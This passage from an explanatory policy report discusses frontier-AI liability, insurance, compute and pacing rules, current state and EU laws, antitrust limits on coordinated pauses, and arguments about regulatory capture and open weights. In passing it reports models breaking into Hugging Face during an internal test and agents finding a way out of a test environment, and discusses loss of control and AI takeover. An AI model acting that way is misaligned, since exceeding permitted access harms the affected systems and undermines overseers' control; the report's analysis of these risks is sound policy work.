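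Ramakrishnan would still make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, such as theft, the victim could take the case to a jury without other evidence that the developer had been careless. He prefers this to treating AI only as a defective product, because product liability does not cover systems that a company uses internally. The models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were in an internal test.

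### Proving that the AI caused the harm

Victims have to prove causation even under strict liability. Suppose a criminal group makes a pathogen with help from an AI model, but also uses textbooks, a second model and a trained biologist. The victims would have to show that the first model made a difference. If the group ran an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer would have no record of what the group asked.

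Weil replies that many AI harms will be traceable to a particular system, unlike the harm from greenhouse gases. This is plausible for an agent that breaks into computers, but OpenAI took days to connect the Hugging Face intrusion with its own test. A victim without help from the developer might never make the connection.

The law can shift some of this burden. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, courts can presume that a defect caused the harm unless the company rebuts this. People can claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses.

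Liability can also discourage the research that would reveal a danger. Ramakrishnan points out that when a company investigates its models' risks, it may create evidence for people who later sue it. He suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, and personal liability for directors who had not hired independent evaluators before a catastrophe. He doubts that such measures would fully solve the problem, and concludes that regulators also need powers to act before harm occurs.

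### When the harm is larger than the company

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages a court might order. A company can lose no more than it owns, so once a possible accident is large enough to bankrupt it, its owners stand to lose no more from an even larger one.

In a hypothetical example, a company worth $100 billion expects to earn $10 billion from a new model. The model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs other people $4 trillion. The expected harm is $200 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $5 billion because it can't lose more than the $100 billion it is worth. Extra safeguards would cost $4 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe.

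Under strict liability, the company would not buy the safeguards, because they would reduce its expected loss by only $2.5 billion. Under negligence, it might buy them, because they would free it from the whole $5 billion if a court would accept them as reasonable care. Ramakrishnan uses this argument against strict liability for catastrophes. The argument depends on the court setting the right standard, and in this example the company would still release a model with an expected harm of $100 billion.

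Weil's solution is for courts to award punitive damages (money beyond compensation for the actual injury) when an AI system causes a small accident related to a much larger danger. The company would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens.

In the example, the company could never pay $3.9 trillion of the catastrophe's cost, so nobody would be charged for an expected $195 billion of harm. Suppose the same flaw also has a 20% chance of causing a small accident, and the safeguards would halve that chance too. To recover the $195 billion through such accidents, a court would have to award $975 billion each time. The company cannot pay that either, but it now has a 20% chance of losing its $100 billion in a small accident, which is much more likely than the catastrophe.

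| Rule | Expected cost without safeguards | Expected cost with safeguards, including their price | The company's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with the safeguards accepted as reasonable care | $5 billion | $4 billion | Buy the safeguards and release |
| Strict liability | $5 billion | $6.5 billion | Release without safeguards |
| Strict liability and punitive damages, 20% chance of a small accident | $25 billion | $16.5 billion | Hold the model back |
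| Strict liability and punitive damages, 1% chance of a small accident | $6 billion | $7 billion | Release without safeguards |

The last two rows show that Weil's method depends on near misses being common. He accepts this, and told readers in a reply that it would not work well if companies expected few warning accidents. He also recognises that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. He would therefore base the award on how far the precautions that prevent small accidents also prevent a catastrophe, but a court would find that hard to measure.

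Punitive damages this large would also face a constitutional challenge. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be lawful, and in the example the company could owe thousands of times the damage caused by a small accident. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises this problem and adds that such awards would send companies a "very oblique and noisy signal" about how to behave. Weil himself thinks legislation is a more likely route than the courts, partly because companies would know the rule before the first accident.

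### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance the more dangerous their models' capabilities are. A company could then train or release a model only if it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy. This would help most when a company's leaders underestimate the danger, because the insurer would have its own money at risk.

Insurers could not cover a catastrophe like the one in the example. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion as an amount insurers could feasibly cover, fully or mostly. That is 0.5% of $4 trillion, and the largest AI companies could pay it themselves.

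Insurance would change a small developer's choices more. A company worth $1 billion that released the same model would have an expected loss of only $50 million. If the law required it to buy $20 billion of cover, a fair premium would be at least $1 billion, so the company would have to make the model safer or give it up.

The nuclear industry is the usual precedent. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes that frontier developers, like nuclear plant operators, should be strictly liable for the worst accidents, up to a fixed limit, and that no one else should be liable. The limit makes the risk insurable and keeps premiums affordable, but victims depend on the government for compensation beyond it.

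*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* goes further, proposing that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers in advance according to the risk they create. This fee would not depend on near misses. In the example, a fee equal to the uncovered expected harm would be $195 billion, and the company would not release the model. But setting the fee requires estimating the 5%, which neither insurers nor governments yet know how to do reliably.

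### Liability that rises with autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, would make liability stricter as AI systems combine autonomy (the ability to act without supervision), generality (the range of tasks they can do), and intelligence (how well they do them). In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes strict, joint and several liability for systems that are strong in all three.

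Aguirre would leave narrow systems under ordinary fault-based rules. A program that predicts protein shapes may do so better than any scientist, but it does only that job and has no goals. A self-driving car acts autonomously, but only on the road. A developer could also avoid strict liability by showing in advance that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that people could reliably control it.

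This gives companies a reason to build useful tools that lack at least one of the three properties. But frontier companies now sell general agents that work for hours without supervision, so their main products would probably fall on the strict side or close to it. Regulators would also need tests for each property, and a customer can make a passive model autonomous by connecting it to ordinary software.

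The Future of Life Institute (2026) has since drafted similar legislation, a strict liability bill that it offers to legislators. The bill would let victims sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering an injury. It would also ban forced arbitration and void any contract that made a customer cover a frontier developer's liability.

### Licences, compute limits and safety cases

A licence requires a company to get permission before it acts, as a drug maker must before it sells a new medicine. A government veto lets the company go ahead unless officials object. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, because the company is then blocked under a licence but can go ahead under a veto.

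A compute limit avoids the need to judge each model. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2024) calls for indefinite limits on the computation used to train any one neural network and on how fast the network may run. He estimates that training GPT-4 took about 10^25 arithmetic operations. His 2025 essay suggests limits of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running it.

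Aguirre reports that the computation used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of a hundred million in ten years. At that rate a hundredfold increase takes two and a half years, so developers would soon reach even a limit set far above the computation used to train GPT-4. But better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of computation, so the limit would have to fall over time to hold capability steady.

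Safety cases address the danger more directly, if outside assessors decide whether to accept them. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He argues that assessors under pressure would probably approve such models anyway, and the companies would carry on with official approval.

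He also thinks safety cases would stop companies too late, and compares them to a plan to brake only near the edge of a cliff. A company that has almost built a dangerous model may already have made discoveries that others can steal. This is a good reason not to rely on safety cases alone, but a regulator still learns something useful when a company cannot explain why its system is safe.

### The AI Futures Project's plan

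The AI Futures Project published a tentative plan for the United States in August 2026. It has four parts, which a government could introduce roughly in order, choosing either the second or the third:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones.
2. Minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research. This would leave 5% for research on capability.
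3. A delay before companies may use a new model for AI research. The group's best guess was nine months after the end of training.
4. A limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per company per month, enforced by independent assessors.

Companies would have to publish most of the results and code produced with the safety share of their compute. Officials would then not need to judge whether each experiment was really about safety, because a company that used this compute to improve capability would be giving the results to its rivals.

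The group itself calls the 1% limit "enormously high". American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. A monthly limit also lets the total risk build up over time. Three companies each running a 1% risk every month would together create a 42% chance of catastrophe over 18 months and 60% over 30 months.

In August the group considered the risk limit the best of the four if governments could run it well. By November its members emphasized compute more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company log everything that runs on its chips, sort the work into capability research and other uses, and publish each category's share after an independent audit. Any work that improves capability would count as capability research, even if it also helped safety.

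They estimate that a 15% limit on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid self-improvement by AI) by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more lasting.

A rule could also increase safety research without slowing capability research, by diverting compute from serving customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds that this could lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule he tested that also cut capability research. But the regulator in his model can delay each advance only for a limited time, and he found much larger reductions in an earlier model where development could slow for years. His result supports starting with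 a safety minimum if legislators will not accept a slowdown.

### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough". He then asked for mandatory testing of the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay goes further and sets out five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports in detail:

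1. Risk assessment. A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
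3. Embedded evaluators, with access roughly like an employee's.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company has to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. Pacing. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block would be a veto rather than a licensing requirement, and Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power, though he expects disputes about how to measure risk. He estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The waiting period would have more effect if AI were improving itself quickly, because each new model would then help more in building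 the next.

The fifth principle could slow development most, but it is the least specific. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows" what pacing means or how a government would carry it out. The AI Futures Project's compute limits are one answer, and Lifland prefers them to the approach he attributes to Amodei, which would block models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had also improved.

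Amodei wants these rules in addition to liability. Mowshowitz quotes his view that complying with them should not protect a company from being sued, and that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. But Amodei would hold companies responsible only when they fail to take reasonable care, and divide responsibility according to fault. He therefore supports something close to a negligence standard rather than the strict, joint and several liability that Aguirre proposes.

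Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto regulation, and Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, who thinks some Republicans may now cooperate.

### What the law requires now

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws aimed at the developers of frontier models.

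| Law | Developers it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties for those that also have over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
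| Illinois's SB 315, in force from the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties to California's, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, with rules for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Extra duties for models presumed to pose systemic risk, generally those trained with more than 10^25 operations | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft |

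California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Ramakrishnan notes that the definition includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Under the California law, a large developer can also be fined for breaking the promises in its published framework. The Midas Project relied on this provision when it accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. But a developer writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons, so the law could not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its general promise to halt.

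The Illinois audits address part of this weakness. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law is the first state law to require such audits every year. An auditor can find that a company has not done what it said it would, but the requirement does not give the auditor a veto.

California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so these fines matter mainly for the bad publicity. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

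None of the four laws limits how fast a company may improve its models. New York came closest to a general ban on dangerous releases. In June 2025 its legislature passed a bill that would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

The EU has the strongest power to stop a model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict the sale of a general-purpose model in Europe or order the company to withdraw it. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promised to go ahead with a model only if they judged its systemic risks acceptable. Each company sets its own criteria, though regulators can examine how it applies them. A company could respond to an EU order by leaving the European market and continuing to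 train elsewhere.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter federal bill in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law.

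The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill's definitions would criminalise AI systems that people already use. This is a serious problem for a criminal law, because developers and users need to know what is illegal. It is also hard to avoid, because a ban that applied only to finished superintelligence might come too late to enforce. The law therefore has to include earlier warning signs, and existing systems already show some of these to a limited degree.

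The bill's supporters could set a measurable level for each trait, or require several traits together, as Aguirre does for liability. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. That ban would not affect most existing products, but lawmakers would still have to specify how much help from AI is allowed, since AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic.

### Effects on innovation and smaller companies

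Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because developers would pay for all the harm their models do but would not receive all the benefits. An open model that can find software flaws may help a few criminals and many more people who defend computer systems. Under strict liability, its developer would pay for the criminals' attacks and get nothing for the attacks the model helped prevent. A court applying negligence could take both into account.

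Weil (2024) puts more weight on the harm that developers cause to others. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* argues that liability deals directly with the main problem, that training and releasing frontier systems endangers people outside the company. A developer whose models hurt nobody would owe no damages, whereas getting a licence takes time and money for safe and dangerous developers alike. The gap between the value developers create and what they can charge for is a good reason to treat open research tools leniently, but a weaker one for a commercial model whose developer can charge for much of its value.

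A related objection is that regulation protects large companies. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) is a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who argued that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. The concern is reasonable for any rule with a fixed cost. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that brought in $20 billion and 20% for one that brought in $100 million.

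The state laws largely avoid this by placing most duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue. Exempting smaller companies is sensible while only rich companies can train frontier models. As training becomes cheaper, a company below the threshold may be able to build a model that is just as dangerous, and a rule based on capability would then work better than one based on revenue.

Liability without insurance can favour small companies too much. A developer with few assets has little to lose in a lawsuit, so it may take risks that a larger rival would avoid. Compulsory insurance corrects this, but the premiums may also keep out careful newcomers. A government could pay for independent safety tests of small developers' models, which would help insurers charge the careful ones less.

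## Who should set the pace, and may companies agree on one?

Congress could take years to pass a law limiting the speed of AI development, while the heads of a few companies could agree on a limit within weeks. American antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses, may forbid such an agreement. Even if it didn't, many people would object to letting the leading companies decide how fast everyone may develop AI.

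### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. These include price fixing and, usually, agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a coordinated pause has the form of an output limit, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

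An agreement between companies on pace may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public.

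In 1969 the Justice Department also accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. The alleged delay would have made people less safe, whereas an AI pause would be meant to protect the public, but both involve rivals agreeing that none of them will get ahead.

AI companies could argue for the rule of reason, which courts sometimes apply to an output limit when they have little experience with that kind of arrangement. Felstead thinks a court might look more kindly on a monitored pause triggered by test results, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought the product. A company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation.

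The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) compares four versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In each version, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and then other developers stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger.

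| Version | What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor and pauses when any company's model fails | Uncertain, because one company's failure still stops the others |
| Pausing agreement | All sign a contract with one another to test, notify and pause | High |
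| Legal requirement | Each obeys a law or regulation | None |

Firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating make a joint pause effective by giving companies the confidence in one another that they now lack. They also make the pause easier to challenge in court, because they are strong evidence of an agreement.

A company can run an antitrust risk by publicly offering to cooperate with competitors, even if none of them accepts. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, settled a case against Valassis, a company that printed advertising inserts. Its chief executive had told investors on a call how he would end a price war if his rival cooperated. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted. In June 2026 Anthropic also made a conditional offer to competitors when it wrote that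 it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, though it was discussing a danger to the public rather than prices.

### Safety standards and output limits

Companies can lawfully cooperate on safety in many ways that do not limit output. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. The largest developers also share some information about risks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Felstead expects courts to uphold most cooperation of this kind, including joint testing and accident reports, if the companies do not exchange prices or release dates.

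A safety standard specifies what a product must achieve before a company sells it, while an output limit specifies how much companies may produce, or when. Suppose three companies adopt a standard that requires outside testers to examine each new model for 30 days. A company that finishes its model on 1 March can release it on 31 March if it passes, still ahead of a rival that finishes in May. If the companies instead agree not to release any model before 1 September, the fastest company gains nothing by finishing early, and customers wait until September however safe the model is.

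The standard preserves competition and extends it to safety, since a company that learns to pass the tests sooner can sell sooner. The standard is therefore much easier to defend under the rule of reason. Pacing through safety cases, as Altman describes it, resembles a standard. A fixed limit on compute for capability research, like the one Larsen and Dean propose, would be an output limit if the companies adopted it by private agreement.

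A shared safety test can amount to an agreement to delay. If three companies agree to release only models that pass a test, and no model can pass it for two years, they have in effect agreed not to release a model for two years. Incumbents can also write a standard to keep others out. In the 1980s American makers of steel electrical conduit packed the annual meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep a plastic rival out of its widely adopted code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the antitrust laws applied to the steel makers' conduct. AI companies that want a standard to survive a legal challenge would do better to let independent experts write it, base it on published tests and apply the same tests to newcomers.

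### How the companies could get permission

The Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors from 2000 until December 2024, when they withdrew them without a replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, complained about this when it asked the agencies for guidance on AI safety. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies were working on new guidelines in July.

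The old guidelines would have done little to help frontier companies. They created a "safety zone" for collaborators that together held no more than 20% of a market. They created another for joint research if at least three independent groups were doing comparable work. An agreement among most of the leading AI companies would meet neither condition.

The table compares the main routes, most of which Felstead discusses.

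| Route | Who has to act | What it gives the companies | Would it cover an agreed pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | A statement of how the agencies would judge an agreement | Only if it said so, and others could still sue |
| Business review letter | Justice Department, at the companies' request | The department's present intention to sue or not over one proposed plan | Possibly, but others could still sue |
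| The research cooperation act of 1993 | Companies notify both agencies | The rule of reason, and single damages instead of triple | Probably not, because it excludes limits on supplying products |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | The president approves an agreement | A defence against antitrust claims | Possibly, if it served national defence |
| New exemption | Congress | Whatever protection Congress writes | Yes, if Congress included pauses |
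| Mandate | Congress, or an agency it has authorised | A legal duty to slow down | Yes |

The first two routes are the quickest but offer the least protection, because neither binds state attorneys general or private parties, who bring most American antitrust cases. A business review could also leave the companies more worried than before if the department declines to say what it would do.

Felstead suggests creating an exemption by amending the 1993 act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, end after a set time and remain open to review. Another model is a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for sharing information and assistance on the risks of frontier models. The institute's draft would protect a warning that agents had found a way out of a test environment, but it is less clear that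 a promise to stop training would count as assistance.

A government mandate is the clearest way to avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Companies may also lobby for such a law together, since the Supreme Court has held since the 1960s that joint lobbying generally does not violate the Sherman Act, even when the proposed law would reduce competition. Asking Congress to moderate the pace, as Amodei's November essay does, therefore carries less legal risk than coordination among companies, which he proposed in September.

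### The subscribers' lawsuit

In the September essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate discussions between the companies, or at least to enable them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework, but added that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption". The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

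On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic*. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They write that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and cite no leaked documents or secret meetings. They present Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as proof of intent.

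The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction on behalf of paying subscribers across the country, who they say will get less for their money if the products improve more slowly. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they do not object to a company slowing down by itself, but do object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between self-interested companies governed its safety. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

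Plaintiffs will probably find the agreement itself hardest to prove. The Supreme Court said in 2007 that they must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just that competitors behaved alike. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, which commits him to nothing. None of the public replies set a speed, a date or a penalty, and Altman described precautions that each company could take alone. Lehane's statement is better evidence for the plaintiffs because it concerns something the companies did together, but joint work on safety tests would be lawful. The outcome could depend on what those weeks of work involved.

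The damages might be small for companies of this size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people pay $20 a month and that a slowdown makes their subscriptions worth 5% less for a year. They would lose $120 million. Tripled, the damages would be $360 million, about two days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. An injunction against coordinating would matter more, and so might a court order to hand over internal messages.

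The waiver Amodei asked for might not have prevented the lawsuit. If an agency had issued it as a promise not to sue, these subscribers could still have sued. To protect the companies from private plaintiffs, the waiver would have had to be based on a statute.

### What officials and antitrust experts think

The Trump administration has shown little sympathy for collaboration among AI companies. In April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but warned companies about sharing information and collaborating, as Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports. In September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs,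 Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, since a company may want a law and want to act before it passes. But Ferguson has reason to be suspicious, because a company would usually prefer rules it negotiated with its rivals to rules Congress wrote.

The companies seem to have asked for more than Amodei's narrow waiver. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A moat, in business slang, is whatever protects a company from competitors. Some senators had been more receptive. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that they had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. Congress had not enacted an exemption by the time the subscribers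 sued.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which collects answers from its panel of antitrust experts. The Chamber asked them to suppose that competing AI companies agree safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, and to say whether the law should treat this as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that agency guidance would still help. Several suggested business review letters.

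Their reasons varied. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another objected to relying on existing law to balance safety against competition, on the grounds that the 1978 engineers' case arguably rules that out and that competition agencies are not qualified to judge safety. A third thought the major developers had already proved they lacked the incentive to be safe, and wanted regulation in advance instead. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber chose the panel itself and reports the balance of opinion in words rather than numbers, so its survey is more useful for the arguments than as a measure of what antitrust lawyers think.

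The companies may also need an exemption less than they suggest. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies. This is probably true of testing, standards and warnings. The argument is less reassuring about an agreed limit on speed, where the law is strictest and where the models of racing discussed earlier suggest coordination would achieve most.

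### The case against letting the leaders hold the brake

An exemption from Congress would remove the legal objection but not the political one. Karpf accepts that Amodei is probably sincere, but argues that his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He writes that the fundamental mistake is to trust the AI industry to regulate itself.

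Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent without the legal backing that bank supervisors have. An evaluator who is embedded at Anthropic, has the same skills as its staff and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people invested in the company's success. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. So far, METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public.

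Concern about regulatory capture predates the debate over AI. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally get the regulation they want, because a rule that costs each customer a little can be worth a great deal to a few producers. In a 2022 essay, the novelist and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow blamed concentration, arguing that hundreds of competing companies rarely agree on what to ask of a regulator, but a handful can. He still wanted governments to regulate, and to keep industries competitive so that no group of companies becomes stronger than its regulator. On this view, a joint slowdown is dangerous partly because it would give the largest AI companies a continuing reason to meet.

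Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, sees a similar problem but draws a different conclusion. In December 2023 he wrote that large technology companies were well represented in Washington and cared more about capturing regulators and preserving their monopolies than about progress. He wanted the government to leave new technologies alone wherever possible. David Sacks agrees. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Semafor reported, and in August 2026 he told Amodei that a new agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he expected the agency to make models wait for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage against China.

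Horowitz has interests of his own, because his firm invests in AI start-ups. It was also among the first funders of a political group that raised more than $100 million in 2025 to oppose strict AI rules. A company can capture policy by preventing regulation as well as by writing it. OpenAI has been accused of doing both. Documents obtained by Time magazine show that the company lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Altman toured the world in 2023 calling for regulation.

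The American laws put most duties on large developers, so the laws passed so far do not look much like an attempt by incumbents to shut out small rivals. A private agreement would not give newcomers this protection, because they would have no say in its terms and no legislator to complain to.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they still propose a structure for safety talks between competitors until Washington has leaders they trust. One can therefore oppose an exemption without opposing all such talks.

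Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, suggests that the company with the best model should abstain from using it for frontier research. This avoids the antitrust problem because no competitor has to agree. The leader would also give up some of its advantage, which answers the suspicion that a slowdown protects whoever is ahead. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small step in this direction. But if the company keeps selling the model, rivals can use it for their own research, so the gap between companies may close without the frontier slowing much. Howard has long worried more about concentration of power than about speed. In a 2023 essay, he argued that licensing AI models would hand them to a few powerful groups, and that societies generally do better when they share knowledge widely.

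### Open weights

Defenders of open weights argue that the best protection against a few companies setting the pace is to let everyone have the models. Setting out Meta's position in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models prevent a small number of companies from concentrating power and let outsiders examine the models for flaws. He accepted that criminals and hostile states would also use them, but expected governments and large institutions, which have far more compute, to run the same models at greater scale and keep the attackers in check. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in June 2025 that anyone who wants AI developed safely should develop it in the open, rather than work "in a dark room" and then tell everyone it is safe.

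Both companies benefit from this view, though that does not make it wrong. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Zuckerberg acknowledged that selling access to models was not Meta's business.

The main reply is that a company cannot take back a model once it has published the weights. It can fix or switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but not the copies on other people's machines, even if testers later discover a dangerous capability. Anyone can also remove a published model's safeguards. In 2023 three researchers spent less than $200 retraining the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 to comply with harmful requests.

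Zuckerberg's claim that strong defenders will check weak attackers is more convincing for software than for biology. When an attacker uses a model to find a flaw in widely used software, a large company can use the same model to find and repair it quickly. A government that learns about a new pathogen has to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and reach millions of people, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. The case for openness is therefore strong for models that testers have found harmless in biology, and weak for a frontier model that nobody has tested thoroughly.

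A company could sell access to each model for a year and let outsiders check it for dangerous capabilities before publishing its weights. Musk's company has done something similar by publishing older Grok models. Delayed publication would give researchers and start-ups good models to work with, but it would not help them compete at the frontier. It also would not satisfy people who think a dangerous model is still dangerous a year later.

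### Would an open race keep power dispersed?

Free competition may not spread power more widely in frontier AI, though people who distrust a coordinated slowdown often assume it would. Felstead notes that the industry is already concentrated at several levels. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and ASML makes nearly all the machines that print the finest circuits on them. The research organisation RAND has found that the market for large AI models has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several.

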